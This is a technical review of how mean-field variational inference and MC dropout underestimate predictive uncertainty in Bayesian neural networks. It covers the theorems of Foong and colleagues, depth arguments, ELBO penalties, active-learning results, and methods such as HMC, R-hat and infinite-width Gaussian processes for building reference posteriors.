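Because the theorems cover every distribution in the two families, the limits should appear even without the ELBO. To check this, Foong and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to two clusters in one dimension and trained networks with 50 hidden units to match its mean and variance at 40 points by minimising the squared error. This objective omits the data likelihood and the penalty for departing from the prior, so it tests only whether the family can produce the desired shape.

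Neither family could fit the target variance. Both had too little variance near the origin and too much further out, and the MC dropout variance was almost flat. The same procedure worked for networks with two hidden layers, which suggests that the failure wasn't due to the optimiser getting stuck.

For networks with one hidden layer, changing the prior, optimiser, temperature or divergence cannot remove the limit while the approximating family stays the same. Theorem 1 also applies to other methods that use independent Gaussian weights, such as the Laplace approximation with a diagonal covariance.

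### Two clusters in two dimensions

Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance, so the theorems alone don't show that the approximations fail. A limit on the approximation is a problem only if the exact posterior doesn't share it. To find out whether it does, Foong and colleagues compared the approximations with two references for the exact posterior.

Their dataset had two inputs and two clusters, centred near $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. The line between the centres passes through the origin, so Theorem 1 applies to it. The network had 50 ReLU units, and the noise standard deviation was fixed at 0.1. Their prior gave the function a standard deviation between 10 and 15 at the clusters. The two references were HMC, with 250,000 samples after 10,000 warm-up steps, and the network's infinite-width Gaussian process.

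The two references were almost indistinguishable, and both were far more uncertain near the origin than at the data. Mean-field inference and MC dropout were about as confident between the clusters as at them. Foong and colleagues' colour scales for the standard deviation run up to 10.3 for the Gaussian process and 8.55 for HMC, but only 1.19 for MC dropout and 0.39 for mean-field inference. These maxima cover the whole plot, including its corners, so they don't measure the error at the origin. At the clusters, the two approximations were somewhat underconfident, as mean-field inference was at the observed inputs in the straight-line example.

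The references indicate that the exact posterior is confident at both clusters and uncertain between them. The theorems show that no mean-field Gaussian or MC dropout distribution on this network can combine the two. The missing uncertainty is therefore due to the approximating family, not the model or a failure of training. Without the theorems, one could suspect that the optimiser had missed a better solution.

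The theorems in the paper by Foong and colleagues limit the variance of the predictions. A conference reviewer objected that textbooks already describe factorised Gaussians as overconfident, but the textbook result concerns the variance of the parameters. Understating that variance can raise the variance of the predictions, as in the straight-line example.

The missing uncertainty also affects decisions. In a toy problem in the 2021 slides, an optimisation algorithm used the model's uncertainty to choose where to evaluate an unknown function next. With mean-field inference, it still had not found the optimum after 15 evaluations. Missing uncertainty can similarly harm active learning, in which a model chooses the examples it learns from.

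### Where the evidence is weaker

The claim about the exact posterior rests on experiments rather than a proof, and Foong and colleagues fairly call their results "strong empirical evidence". The two references agree, which is reassuring because their errors come from different sources, the finite run of HMC and the infinite width of the Gaussian process. An HMC run that missed part of the posterior would also usually understate the spread, so incomplete sampling is unlikely to explain the wide error bars in the gap.

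The size of the failure depends on the prior. When Foong and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller prior weights, both approximations tended to be less overconfident between the clusters and more underconfident at them. The direction of the errors stayed the same, but this evidence comes from only two priors.

The evidence outside the lines that Theorem 1 covers is experimental. Foong and colleagues placed pairs of clusters at random in a five-dimensional space and drew the outputs from the infinite-width Gaussian process. With exact inference in that Gaussian process, uncertainty increased between the clusters. Mean-field inference and MC dropout often gave less uncertainty between the clusters than at them. This suggests the problem is not confined to lines through the origin.

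It is less clear how often such gaps matter when the input has many dimensions. Test points may rarely lie between training points, because the region that the training points enclose can be a tiny part of the space. According to the conference's meta-review, the experiments by Foong and colleagues support claims only about small, low-dimensional datasets.

The evidence also comes from regression. The bounds apply to each output of a network, including the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. But the uncertainty of a class probability depends on the means of those scores as well as their variances. Haußmann and colleagues compared several methods on a toy classification problem with data missing from one region. HMC most clearly distinguished uncertainty caused by overlapping classes from uncertainty caused by lack of data. This fits the regression results, but one toy problem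 is not enough to establish that classifiers fail in the same way.

The type of hidden unit matters too. The proof of Theorem 2 covers any activation function whose square is convex. This excludes tanh, so the 2019 result for tanh networks is still supported only by experiments. The 2019 paper also mentions one exception, in which a mean-field network with radial basis units seemed to show uncertainty in a gap. Each of those units responds only near its own centre, so its weight can vary without disturbing the fit elsewhere.

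Mean-field inference fails differently in very wide tanh networks. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that as the width grows, the best mean-field predictions approach those of the prior, whatever the data. The result assumes Gaussian noise and an odd activation function, meaning one with $\phi(-a)=-\phi(a)$, such as tanh. The exact posterior instead approaches the posterior of a Gaussian process conditioned on the data. In a test with two observations, at −1 and +1, networks with more than about 1,000 hidden units had a mean prediction within about 0.01 of the prior mean of zero. Such a network is just as uncertain at the observations as in the gap between them. The theorem does not extend to ReLU networks in general, although in the paper's experiments these also fitted the data worse as they became wider.

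Rønning and colleagues found that mean-field intervals in the gap between two regions of data became wider when they went from 5 to 100 hidden units. This is consistent with Theorem 1 because the larger network's intervals were also too wide at the data, and the theorem allows wide intervals in the gap in that case. They describe the networks as having one layer, but the smaller one had 41 parameters, while a network with one input and one hidden layer of 5 units has 16. The extra parameters suggest a second hidden layer, in which case the theorem would not apply to the network.

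## What deeper networks can represent and what training finds

With one hidden layer, the approximating family may contain no good approximation in the gaps between clusters of data. Foong and colleagues also proved that adding a second hidden layer removes this limitation, but in their experiments training still lost the uncertainty in those gaps.

### What a second hidden layer adds

**Theorem 3.** Let $g$ be any continuous function and $h$ any continuous, non-negative function on a closed and bounded region of the input space. For every $\epsilon>0$, there is a ReLU network with two hidden layers and a mean-field Gaussian distribution over its weights such that, everywhere in the region,

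$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]-g(x)\big|<\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \big|\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]-h(x)\big|<\epsilon.$$

The same holds for MC dropout, provided that it never drops the inputs.

The proof for mean-field Gaussians needs only two units in the second hidden layer, one for the mean and one for the variance. If $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$ are their inputs, the output is

$$f(x) = w_1\psi(a_1(x)) + w_2\psi(a_2(x)) + b.$$

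If the weights below these units have tiny variances, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are practically fixed functions. The first hidden layer can make them approximate any continuous functions, so we can choose $a_1 \approx g-\min g$ and $a_2\approx\sqrt{h}$. If $w_1$ is fixed near 1, $b$ is fixed near $\min g$, and $w_2$ is a standard normal variable, the output is approximately $g(x)+w_2\sqrt{h(x)}$, which has mean $g$ and variance $h$. The uncertain weight $w_2$ can multiply a function of any shape, including one that is high in the gap and low at the data, whereas each uncertain output weight in a network with one hidden layer multiplies a single ReLU.

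All the randomness comes from one weight, so the construction gets other features of the posterior wrong. If the data leave two gaps, a sampled function that is one standard deviation above the mean in one gap is also one standard deviation above it in the other. An exact posterior would usually let the function's values in the two gaps vary more freely. The theorem doesn't cover these covariances between outputs or the shape of the distribution at each input.

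The dropout proof shows how odd that shape can be. It uses two identical units with output weights 1 and −1, which cancel unless dropout removes exactly one of them. At a dropout rate of 5%, about 90% of the samples are at the mean and the rest are 3.2 standard deviations above or below it. The variance is correct, but a 90% interval computed from the samples would have almost no width.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) prove a stronger result in *Liberty or Depth*, showing that under mild conditions a mean-field network with two hidden layers can match the whole predictive density at each input if the second layer is wide enough. In the thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), Farquhar explains that the proof needs only one random number, which the network transforms differently at each input. This result, too, therefore leaves open whether the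 network can match covariances between outputs. Farquhar also warns that the required widths and small weight variances may give a very low ELBO, so variational inference may not find these distributions.

### Depth without a cure

To measure what training finds, Foong and colleagues define the overconfidence ratio

$$\gamma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{GP}}[f(x)]}{\mathrm{Var}_{q}[f(x)]}},$$

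where the numerator comes from exact inference in the infinite-width version of the network. A ratio of 10 means that the error bars are ten times too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means that they are too wide.

They returned to their two clusters in two dimensions and trained networks of increasing depth, always 50 units wide. They reduced the prior scale of the weights with depth to keep the prior spread of the function at the clusters roughly constant. They computed the ratio at 300 points along the line through both clusters. Mean-field inference and MC dropout were often about ten times too confident in the gap and somewhat too uncertain at the clusters. Adding layers did not fix these errors. A smaller prior scale shifted them as it had with one hidden layer, and the excess uncertainty at the data grew with depth.

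HMC agreed closely with the infinite-width reference in networks with one or two hidden layers, but Foong and colleagues could not ensure that it converged in deeper ones. Beyond two layers, the ratio therefore compares a network of width 50 with an infinitely wide one, and the difference in width could account for some of the discrepancy. The two-layer result is firmer, but 50 units might still be too few, because Theorem 3 guarantees a good approximation only if the network is wide enough.

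### Starting from a good solution

Foong and colleagues tested this by starting training from a good solution. They drew data from the infinite-width Gaussian process, so that the model suited the data, and fixed the noise at its true level. For 50,000 steps, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units to match the mean and variance of the exact Gaussian process posterior. They then shifted the objective towards the ELBO in stages and finished with 100,000 steps on the ELBO alone. By the end, the network had lost the uncertainty in the gap, and the same happened with MC dropout trained on its own objective.

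So neither width nor a bad starting point was the obstacle. The likely reason is that the ELBO penalizes each weight separately for departing from its prior. A zero-mean weight whose standard deviation is 1% of its prior value lowers the ELBO by about 4.1 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of the ELBO). A network with one input and two hidden layers of 50 units has 2,701 weights and biases, so fixing all of them this tightly would lower the ELBO by about 11,000 nats. The data term covers only the training points, so uncertainty in the gap does not raise it.

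The experiment does not prove that the best possible ELBO solution lacks uncertainty in the gap, because training from this starting point might have missed a better solution.

### When the ELBO prefers the prior

In one simple model, the objective is provably at fault. Coker and colleagues had shown that very wide mean-field networks with odd activation functions ignore the data. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, work out the linear case, which is simple enough to follow by hand. With one input and $M$ hidden units, the network is

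$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} b_m a_m x,$$

with prior variance 1 for each $a_m$ and $1/M$ for each $b_m$. As the network widens, its exact posterior approaches that of an ordinary regression line through the origin with a standard normal prior on the slope.

For ten observations with noise variance 1, a mean squared input of 1 and a least-squares slope of 1, the exact posterior for the slope in the wide limit has mean 0.91 and variance 0.09. The mean-field family contains an almost perfect match, in which one output weight is fixed near 1, the corresponding input weight has mean 0.91 and variance 0.09, and all the other weights stay near zero.

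It nevertheless does not maximize the ELBO. Zhang and Randrianarisoa show that, in a network with $M$ hidden units, the way to produce a mean slope $w>0$ with the smallest increase in distance from the prior is to use a single hidden unit, which adds at least $\sqrt{M}\,w$. The fit improves by at most $10w-5w^2$. With 100 or more units, the added distance is at least $10w$, so no positive mean slope improves the ELBO. With 101 units, the best mean-field solution gives the slope a mean of 0 and a variance of about 0.84.

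The exact posterior avoids this penalty through correlations. Reversing the signs of both $a_m$ and $b_m$ leaves the function unchanged, and the Gaussian prior gives both settings the same density, so the exact posterior mean of every weight is also zero. The mean slope of 0.91 comes entirely from the positive correlation between $a_m$ and $b_m$. With 100 units, a correlation of only about 0.09 within each pair is enough to produce it. A mean-field approximation has no such correlations, so it must either give both weights of some unit nonzero means and incur the penalty, or lose the slope.

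Other symmetries depend on the prior, as *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) explains. Swapping hidden units leaves the posterior unchanged if all units have the same prior. Doubling an input weight and halving the matching output weight also preserves the function, but ordinary priors assign different densities to the two settings.

ReLU networks lack the sign symmetry, but swapping their hidden units still leaves the function unchanged. If 50 hidden units all play different roles, a mean-field fit covers only one of the $3\times10^{64}$ equivalent arrangements, so its ELBO can be up to 148 nats lower than that of an approximation covering them all. Missing the other arrangements does not affect predictions. But units left at the prior are interchangeable and incur no such loss, so maximising the ELBO can favour solutions that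 use fewer units. In a trained network, the effect may be much smaller than this upper limit.

### Giving the data more weight

Practitioners often counter underfitting by multiplying the ELBO's penalty for distance from the prior by a temperature $T<1$. This is equivalent to raising the likelihood alone to the power $1/T$, whereas a cold posterior sharpens the prior too. Zhang and Randrianarisoa ask how fast $T$ must fall as the network widens. They find that the mean and the variance need different rates:

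- If $T$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, a suitable constant recovers the exact mean, but the variance stays at its prior value.
- If $T$ falls in proportion to $1/M$, a suitable constant recovers the exact variance, but the mean has already moved to the least-squares prediction.

No schedule of the form $T=\tau/M^c$ recovers both the exact predictive mean and the exact variance. In a simulation with 40 observations and two inputs, the exact prediction at a test point had mean 1.03 and variance 0.25. At very large widths, the $1/\sqrt{M}$ schedule gave the right mean but a variance of about 0.5, and the $1/M$ schedule gave the right variance but a mean of about 2.05.

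These results concern the best solution in a linear network with one hidden layer. They show that tuning a temperature until the predictions fit well can leave the uncertainty wrong. They do not show whether gradient training would reach the best solution, or whether the same rates apply to ReLU networks.

### The case for depth

Farquhar and colleagues argue that assuming independent weights matters less as a network gets deeper, because multiplying the weights of successive layers creates correlations. For example, suppose the straight line is written as $f(x)=b(c+ax)$, with $c$ fixed near 2, $a$ fixed near −1, and $b$ a standard normal variable. The variance of $f(x)$ is about $(2-x)^2$, which is lowest at $x=2$. With an independent intercept and slope, it would always be lowest at $x=0$.

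In linear networks, three layers of independent (mean-field) weights can provably produce a correlation between any two entries of the overall weight matrix. The proof doesn't show that every pattern of correlations is possible. For 50 by 50 matrices, three mean-field layers have 15,000 parameters, whereas a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix has over 3 million. A partial extension to nonlinear networks covers leaky ReLUs but not ordinary ReLUs, whose outputs can be zero.

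As further evidence, they used HMC to sample the posteriors of small classifiers with about 1,000 parameters, then fitted Gaussians with and without correlations to a single peak. In shallow networks, leaving out the correlations lost a lot of information, but the loss fell rapidly with depth. Farquhar advises against relying on the results for the deepest ReLU networks, whose HMC samples reached less than 95% accuracy, compared with 99% for shallower ones. Farquhar later examined HMC samples from larger image networks and found more correlations in the middle and later layers. The comparison is also between distributions over weights, where a small loss can still accompany large errors in predictive variance.

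In the thesis, Farquhar tested uncertainty in a gap directly by training mean-field networks with 100 units per layer on noisy points from a sine wave, with 750 points on each side of a wide gap. A one-layer network showed little extra uncertainty in the gap. A three-layer network showed clearly more, though less than HMC. This is one favourable example, and Farquhar tried temperatures between 0.1 and 100 to balance the prior against the data. It shows that training can find a deep mean-field solution with uncertainty in the gap, but not that training with the ordinary ELBO usually will.

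### Different standards for a good approximation

The two groups accept each other's theorems but reach different conclusions, mainly because they judge approximations differently. Foong and colleagues compare predictions with those of exact inference under the same prior, without tempering, and scale the prior to keep the functions reasonable. Farquhar and colleagues rely on classification benchmarks and on distances between weight distributions. Farquhar objects that Foong and colleagues experiment on very small networks and datasets, whereas mean-field inference is more typical with larger ones.

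This objection matters to someone choosing a method for image classification, but good benchmark results cannot show that an approximation matches the exact posterior. The benchmark results are also less favourable to the mean-field approximation than Farquhar suggests. The thesis compares published ImageNet results for two versions of SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during training, and describes the difference as marginal. For a ResNet-152, ignoring correlations gave slightly higher accuracy (80.0% against 79.1%) but doubled the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.028 to 0.057.

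A deeper network is also a different model with a different posterior. Replacing a shallow network that has correlated weights with a deep mean-field one therefore changes both the model and the approximation, so it cannot identify which caused a failure. The replacement may still be a sensible use of computing power, but Foong and colleagues provide stronger evidence about the cause.

Farquhar acknowledges that practitioners rarely use mean-field variational inference because its results are poor, and attributes part of the problem to noisy gradients during training. Samples from a Gaussian over $D$ weights with standard deviation $\sigma$ typically lie about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ from the mean, which is $1{,}000\,\sigma$ for a million weights. They also lie far from one another, so gradients estimated from a few samples vary widely. Farquhar proposes a distribution whose samples stay closer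 to the mean, which reduces this variation. Noisy gradients are an optimisation problem, and fixing them would not change which solutions have the highest ELBO.

### Choosing data with the wrong uncertainty

Foong and colleagues also tested whether the lost uncertainty matters in active learning, again using the *naval* dataset, which has 14 inputs and 11,934 points. Each model started with five random training points and then made 50 additions, each time choosing the point with the highest predictive variance and retraining. They also trained the same models on randomly chosen points for comparison. The table gives the root-mean-square test error after 50 additions, averaged over 20 random seeds. A model that always predicted zero would score about 1.

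| Model and selection | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite width, active | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Infinite width, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, active | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout, active | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

With exact inference in the infinite-width model, active selection cut the error to about a third of that from random selection, but it raised the error about sixfold for mean-field inference with one hidden layer. When training points were selected at random, the mean-field error was 0.15, close to the exact model's 0.12. The mean-field network could therefore learn the task reasonably well, but its uncertainty estimates led to poor choices of training points.

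The data form clusters at different distances from the origin. The mean-field network selected too many points from the outer clusters and none from the clusters nearest the origin, which lie roughly between the others. This fits Theorem 1, though the theorem's bound is weak with so many inputs. MC dropout failed differently, by staying uncertain about clusters it had already sampled heavily.

Adding layers reduced the damage from active selection, but active selection clearly helped only for MC dropout with three hidden layers, where it lowered the error from 0.43 to 0.38. For mean-field networks, the gap between active and random selection closed partly because deeper networks learned less well from the same number of random points. Their error with random selection rose from 0.15 to 0.32 as layers were added.

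Active learning is an imperfect test of a posterior, because each model trains on a different, deliberately unrepresentative set of points. Farquhar raises this general problem in the thesis. But the infinite-width model also chose its own points and benefited greatly, so selection bias alone cannot explain the contrast. A difference in width might explain some of it. Foong and colleagues didn't run HMC on the finite networks, because it would have taken too long to converge after each of the 50 additions.

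## Building a reference posterior on a small problem

Foong and colleagues could blame the approximation for the missing uncertainty because they had a reference posterior for the same model. Setting up such a comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose a problem that is small enough for accurate inference but can still show the failure. To study lost uncertainty between clusters, the data must contain a gap.
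2. Fix the architecture, prior, likelihood and data, including the noise level and the temperature.
3. Compute the reference in two ways that are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason.
4. Compare the approximation's predictions with the reference's, both near the data and where the failure should appear.
5. If the reference itself predicts badly, change the prior or the likelihood and compute it again.

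The comparison should use predictions because very different weights can produce the same function. In *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025) fitted a network with two sine units to 20 noisy points. HMC gave one unit a frequency of 4.00, a phase of 6.29 and an output weight of 0.40. Variational inference gave the same unit values of −4.05, −0.072 and −0.39. These are nearly the same function, since a phase of 6.29 is about $2\pi$, which is equivalent to zero, and reversing all three signs leaves the unit's output unchanged.

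### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Neal (2012) notes in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* that HMC's first use in statistics was on neural networks. HMC treats the negative log posterior as a landscape and the current weights as the position of a ball on it. Each round has three stages.

First, the sampler gives the ball a random push by drawing a momentum $r$ from a standard normal distribution, with one component per weight. Next, it follows the ball's path for $L$ "leapfrog" steps of size $\epsilon$. In each step, the slope changes the momentum by half a step, the momentum moves the weights by a full step, and the slope at the new position supplies the other half:

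$$r \leftarrow r+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon r,\qquad r\leftarrow r+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}).$$

Finally, the sampler compares the total energy at the two ends of the path and accepts the new weights $\theta^*$ with probability

$$\alpha=\min\big(1,\;e^{H(\theta,r)-H(\theta^*,r^*)}\big),\qquad H(\theta,r)=-\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})+\tfrac12 r^\top r.$$

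If HMC rejects the proposed weights, it counts the old weights again as the next sample. The unknown evidence $p(\mathcal{D})$ drops out of both the slope and the energy difference, so HMC doesn't need it.

A perfectly simulated path would conserve energy, so the sampler would accept every proposal. The acceptance test corrects for the error from finite steps. According to *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (2011), that error grows with the square of the step size on long paths. Halving the step size therefore cuts the error to about a quarter but doubles the gradient computations needed to cover the same distance.

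The straight-line posterior for inputs 1, 2 and 3 has a standard deviation of 0.24 along its narrowest direction and 0.86 along its widest. The leapfrog path becomes unstable if the step size exceeds twice the smaller standard deviation, or 0.48. With a step size of 0.2, about 7 steps are enough to make the position along the wide direction nearly independent of where it started. One or two steps would produce a slow random walk, and about 27 would bring the path back to its starting point. NUTS avoids these wasted steps by ending a path when it begins to turn back.

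*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that tuning gets harder as networks grow. Thiagarajan and colleagues report that the computation needed for one independent sample scales roughly as $D^{5/4}$ for $D$ weights, so ten times as many weights require about 18 times as much computation. HMC is also a local method. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) describes it as efficient within one basin but unreliable at crossing between basins.

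### What R-hat can detect

The usual convergence check runs several chains from different starting points and asks whether they agree. For a single quantity, such as one weight or the prediction at one input, let $W$ be the average variance within a chain, $B/N$ the variance of the chain means, and $N$ the number of draws per chain. Then

$$\widehat{R}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+\frac{1}{N}B}{W}}.$$

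If all the chains sample the same distribution, $\widehat{R}$ is close to 1. In practice, we split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, which also exposes a chain that is still drifting.

Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) show in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that this formula can miss a chain with the right mean but the wrong spread. When they gave one of four chains a third of the variance of the others, $\widehat{R}$ stayed well under 1.1, a common threshold at the time. This is a serious weakness when the spread is the quantity of interest. Their improved version replaces the draws with their ranks and also compares the draws' distances from the median. They recommend at least four chains, an $\widehat{R}$ below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400, meaning the correlated draws carry at least as much information as 400 independent ones.

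For a neural network, $\widehat{R}$ computed on the weights can falsely indicate that the chains have not converged. Suppose that a tanh unit has an output weight near 2 in one chain, and that the same unit has all its signs reversed in another, with an output weight near −2. Both chains represent the same function, but if the standard deviation within each chain is 0.1, $\widehat{R}$ for that weight is about 28. Computing $\widehat{R}$ on predictions removes this problem.

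But the choice of inputs then matters, because all chains that fit the data make similar predictions at the data. $\widehat{R}$ can be close to 1 there while the chains disagree in the gap. Sommer and Rügamer also warn that diagnostics based on predictions can make chains look more alike than they are, and they consider convergence checks for Bayesian neural networks an open problem. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, call the general problem "essentially unsolved". They compute $\widehat{R}$ at separate quantiles to reveal disagreement in the tails.

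Even perfect agreement among the chains doesn't prove convergence, because they may all have missed the same part of the posterior. If a random starting point leads to a particular peak 10% of the time, four chains will all miss it with probability 66%, and twenty chains with probability 12%. $\widehat{R}$ would not detect the missing peak in either case.

Starting every chain from the same place makes this more likely. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026), the new samplers and NUTS all start from the same MAP estimate on the Boston Housing data, so agreement between them would be little evidence about whether there are peaks elsewhere. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stronger check for its hardest cases, running four samplers that explore the weights in different ways. But all four still move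 step by step from where they start, so a reference that needs no sampling is a valuable addition.

### The infinite-width limit

Take a network with one hidden layer of $M$ units whose output weights have prior variance $v/M$. Under the prior, the output is a sum of $M$ independent terms, each with a variance proportional to $1/M$. As $M$ grows, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any fixed set of inputs jointly Gaussian, with covariance

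$$k(x,x') = v_b + v\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(a(x))\,\psi(a(x'))\big],$$

where $a(x)$ is the input to a hidden unit, $\psi$ is the activation function and $v_b$ is the variance of the output bias. The prior must therefore have independent weights with mean zero and finite variance, and the variance must shrink in proportion to the number of inputs to the layer. With a fixed variance for every weight, the output variance would grow without limit. Sheinkman and Wade credit Radford Neal with the result for one hidden layer, Matthews and colleagues with the extension to any depth, and Hron and colleagues with a similar result for the posterior.

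Regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ then has an exact solution, which Haußmann and colleagues give as

$$\mu_* = k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_*^2 = k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_*.$$

Here, $K$ contains the covariances between training inputs, $k_*$ those between the training inputs and the test input, and $y$ the observed outputs.

With two observations, computing the exact posterior needs only a 2 by 2 matrix. The example here is a ReLU network with standard normal input weights and biases, output weights of variance $2/M$ and no output bias. The observations are at −1 and 1, with noise variance 0.01. The covariances are $k(-1,-1)=k(1,1)=2$, $k(-1,1)=0.637$, $k(0,\pm1)=1.068$ and $k(0,0)=1$. The exact variance is 0.0099 at the observations and 0.138 halfway between them. For the straight line from the earlier example with the same noise, the variances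 are 0.0100 and 0.0050, so variance rises between the observations under the network but falls under the line.

The example also shows how much a mean-field approximation must underestimate the uncertainty at 0. If it matches the exact variance at both observations, its variance at 0 is at most 0.020 by Theorem 1 of Foong and colleagues, so its standard deviation there is too small by a factor of at least 2.6, whatever the network's width.

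A narrow network departs from the infinite-width limit. For one hidden layer of $M$ ReLU units without an output bias, the prior has an excess kurtosis of $15/M$, compared with zero for a Gaussian. That is 0.3 for 50 units and 0.0075 for 2,000, so the narrower network's prior has somewhat heavier tails. The error in the posterior also depends on the data and has no such simple formula. The formula for $\sigma_*^2$ doesn't contain the observed outputs, so surprising observations can't widen the infinite network's error bars. They can widen a finite network's, because the data also change what the hidden units respond to.

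Running HMC at several widths directly tests whether the real network is close to the infinite-width limit. Foong and colleagues found near-perfect agreement with 50 units, which is encouraging, but the result may not hold on other datasets. The limit also keeps the training set fixed while the network widens, so it may poorly describe a network with 50 units fitted to 10,000 observations.

### An exact answer for a modified prior

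With their finite set of inner-weight settings, Fisher and Marzouk avoid both sampling chains and infinite width. Once the inner weights are fixed, the rest is Bayesian linear regression on the outputs of the last hidden layer. Each setting $j$ therefore gives a Gaussian prediction with a known mean $m_j$ and variance $s_j^2$, and the exact posterior predictive is

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D})=\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(y_*;\,m_j,s_j^2),\qquad \pi_j\propto \mathcal{N}\big(y;\,0,\tfrac1M Z_j^\top Z_j+\sigma^2I\big).$$

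The columns of $Z_j$ are the hidden-layer outputs for the training inputs. The weight $\pi_j$ measures how well setting $j$ explains the data after averaging over the output weights, assuming all settings are equally likely beforehand.

The number of settings that matter depends on the size of the problem. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of Fisher and Marzouk's 200,000 random settings had a weight above one in a million. With more inputs, and about as many observations as hidden units, often only one did. The posterior may really have a single peak, or the random settings may have been too sparse. A network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units has 10,000 inner weights, and 200,000 points cover a space of that dimension very thinly. Fisher and Marzouk report similar results with fewer settings, but smaller random sets would probably miss the same rare, well-fitting settings.

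So they also constructed 1,000 settings that all fit the data equally well. The predictions then had several separate peaks even with equal numbers of observations and hidden units, and they did not become more certain as the numbers of inputs, hidden units and observations increased in proportion. This second result concerns a prior built from the training data, so it does not show how an ordinary Gaussian prior behaves.

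Approximations based on a single Gaussian work poorly when the posterior has separate peaks. Suppose half the posterior predicts values near −1 and half near 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A Gaussian centred on one peak misses half the probability. A Gaussian with the correct overall mean and variance has its highest density at 0, where the exact posterior has almost none. Fisher and Marzouk argue that an approximation built around one good setting would still be too narrow even if a continuous prior filled the space between the peaks.

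### Measuring the distance to the reference

For regression, the simplest measure is the variance ratio at each input,

$$\rho(x)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_q[f(x)]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}[f(x)]},$$

where values below 1 indicate overconfidence. The overconfidence ratio of Foong and colleagues is $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. Both variances should exclude observation noise, because a large noise term common to the two would push the ratio towards 1. Averaging over all inputs is also risky, since an excess at the data can cancel a shortage in the gap.

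For classification, let $p_n(c)$ and $q_n(c)$ be the probabilities that the reference and the approximation give to class $c$ at test input $n$. Top-class agreement is the share of the $N$ test inputs at which both favour the same class, and total variation is half the summed difference in probabilities:

$$A=\frac1N\sum_n \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_c q_n(c)=\arg\max_c p_n(c)\big],\qquad \mathrm{TV}=\frac1N\sum_n\frac12\sum_c\big|q_n(c)-p_n(c)\big|.$$

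Agreement alone cannot detect overconfidence because it only checks whether both methods predict the same class. If the reference gives two classes 60% and 40% while the approximation gives them 99% and 1%, agreement is perfect but the total variation is 0.39.

Total variation also works for regression, with an integral in place of the sum over classes. It can detect differences in shape that the variance misses. In the example with peaks at −1 and 1, the Gaussian with the correct mean and variance has a variance ratio of 1 but a total variation of about 0.76, where 1 would mean no overlap.

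Sampling error limits the precision of all these measures. With 400 independent draws from a roughly Gaussian distribution, an estimated variance has a standard error of about 7%. Computing the same distance between two independent runs of the reference shows how large a difference must be to stand out from sampling error.

### Why test scores cannot replace the reference

Held-out likelihood and calibration take much less computation because they don't require a reference posterior, but they can be badly misleading. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) show this in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, which compares ten methods with HMC on small problems, using the same standard normal prior on the weights and the true noise level throughout.

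The first regression task had 80 training points from the curve $0.1x^3$, with none between −1 and 1. The second had 82 points from a sine-like curve, only two of them in a wider central region. The network had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. The table shows the average log density of the test outputs, where higher is better, and the average width and the coverage of the 95% intervals. Probabilistic backpropagation (PBP) approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, and stochastic-gradient HMC computes gradients on small batches of data.

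| Method | Log density, cubic | Interval width, cubic | Log density, sine | Coverage, sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | −0.42 | 3.09 | −1.40 | 86% |
| Mean-field | −0.45 | 3.24 | −41.12 | 46% |
| PBP | −0.25 | 2.01 | −106.78 | 32% |
| Deep ensemble | −0.27 | 2.12 | −6.65 | 84% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | −0.53 | 3.71 | −1.27 | 86% |

On the cubic, seven of the ten methods scored better than HMC, and PBP scored best. Observation noise alone would give an interval width of 1.96, so PBP's width of 2.01 includes almost no uncertainty about the function. PBP scored well because its mean prediction happened to be accurate in the gap, where HMC's wide error bars lowered its log density. On the sine-like curve, where the function was harder to guess in the middle, PBP scored worst. Yao and colleagues judged stochastic-gradient HMC the most similar to HMC, yet it had the lowest score on the cubic.

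Calibration did not distinguish the methods either, because every method's 95% intervals covered all the test outputs on the cubic. The average width is also misleading, because the mean-field intervals were slightly wider than HMC's on average but too narrow in the gap.

Yao and colleagues conclude that test scores mix up the quality of the model with the quality of the inference.

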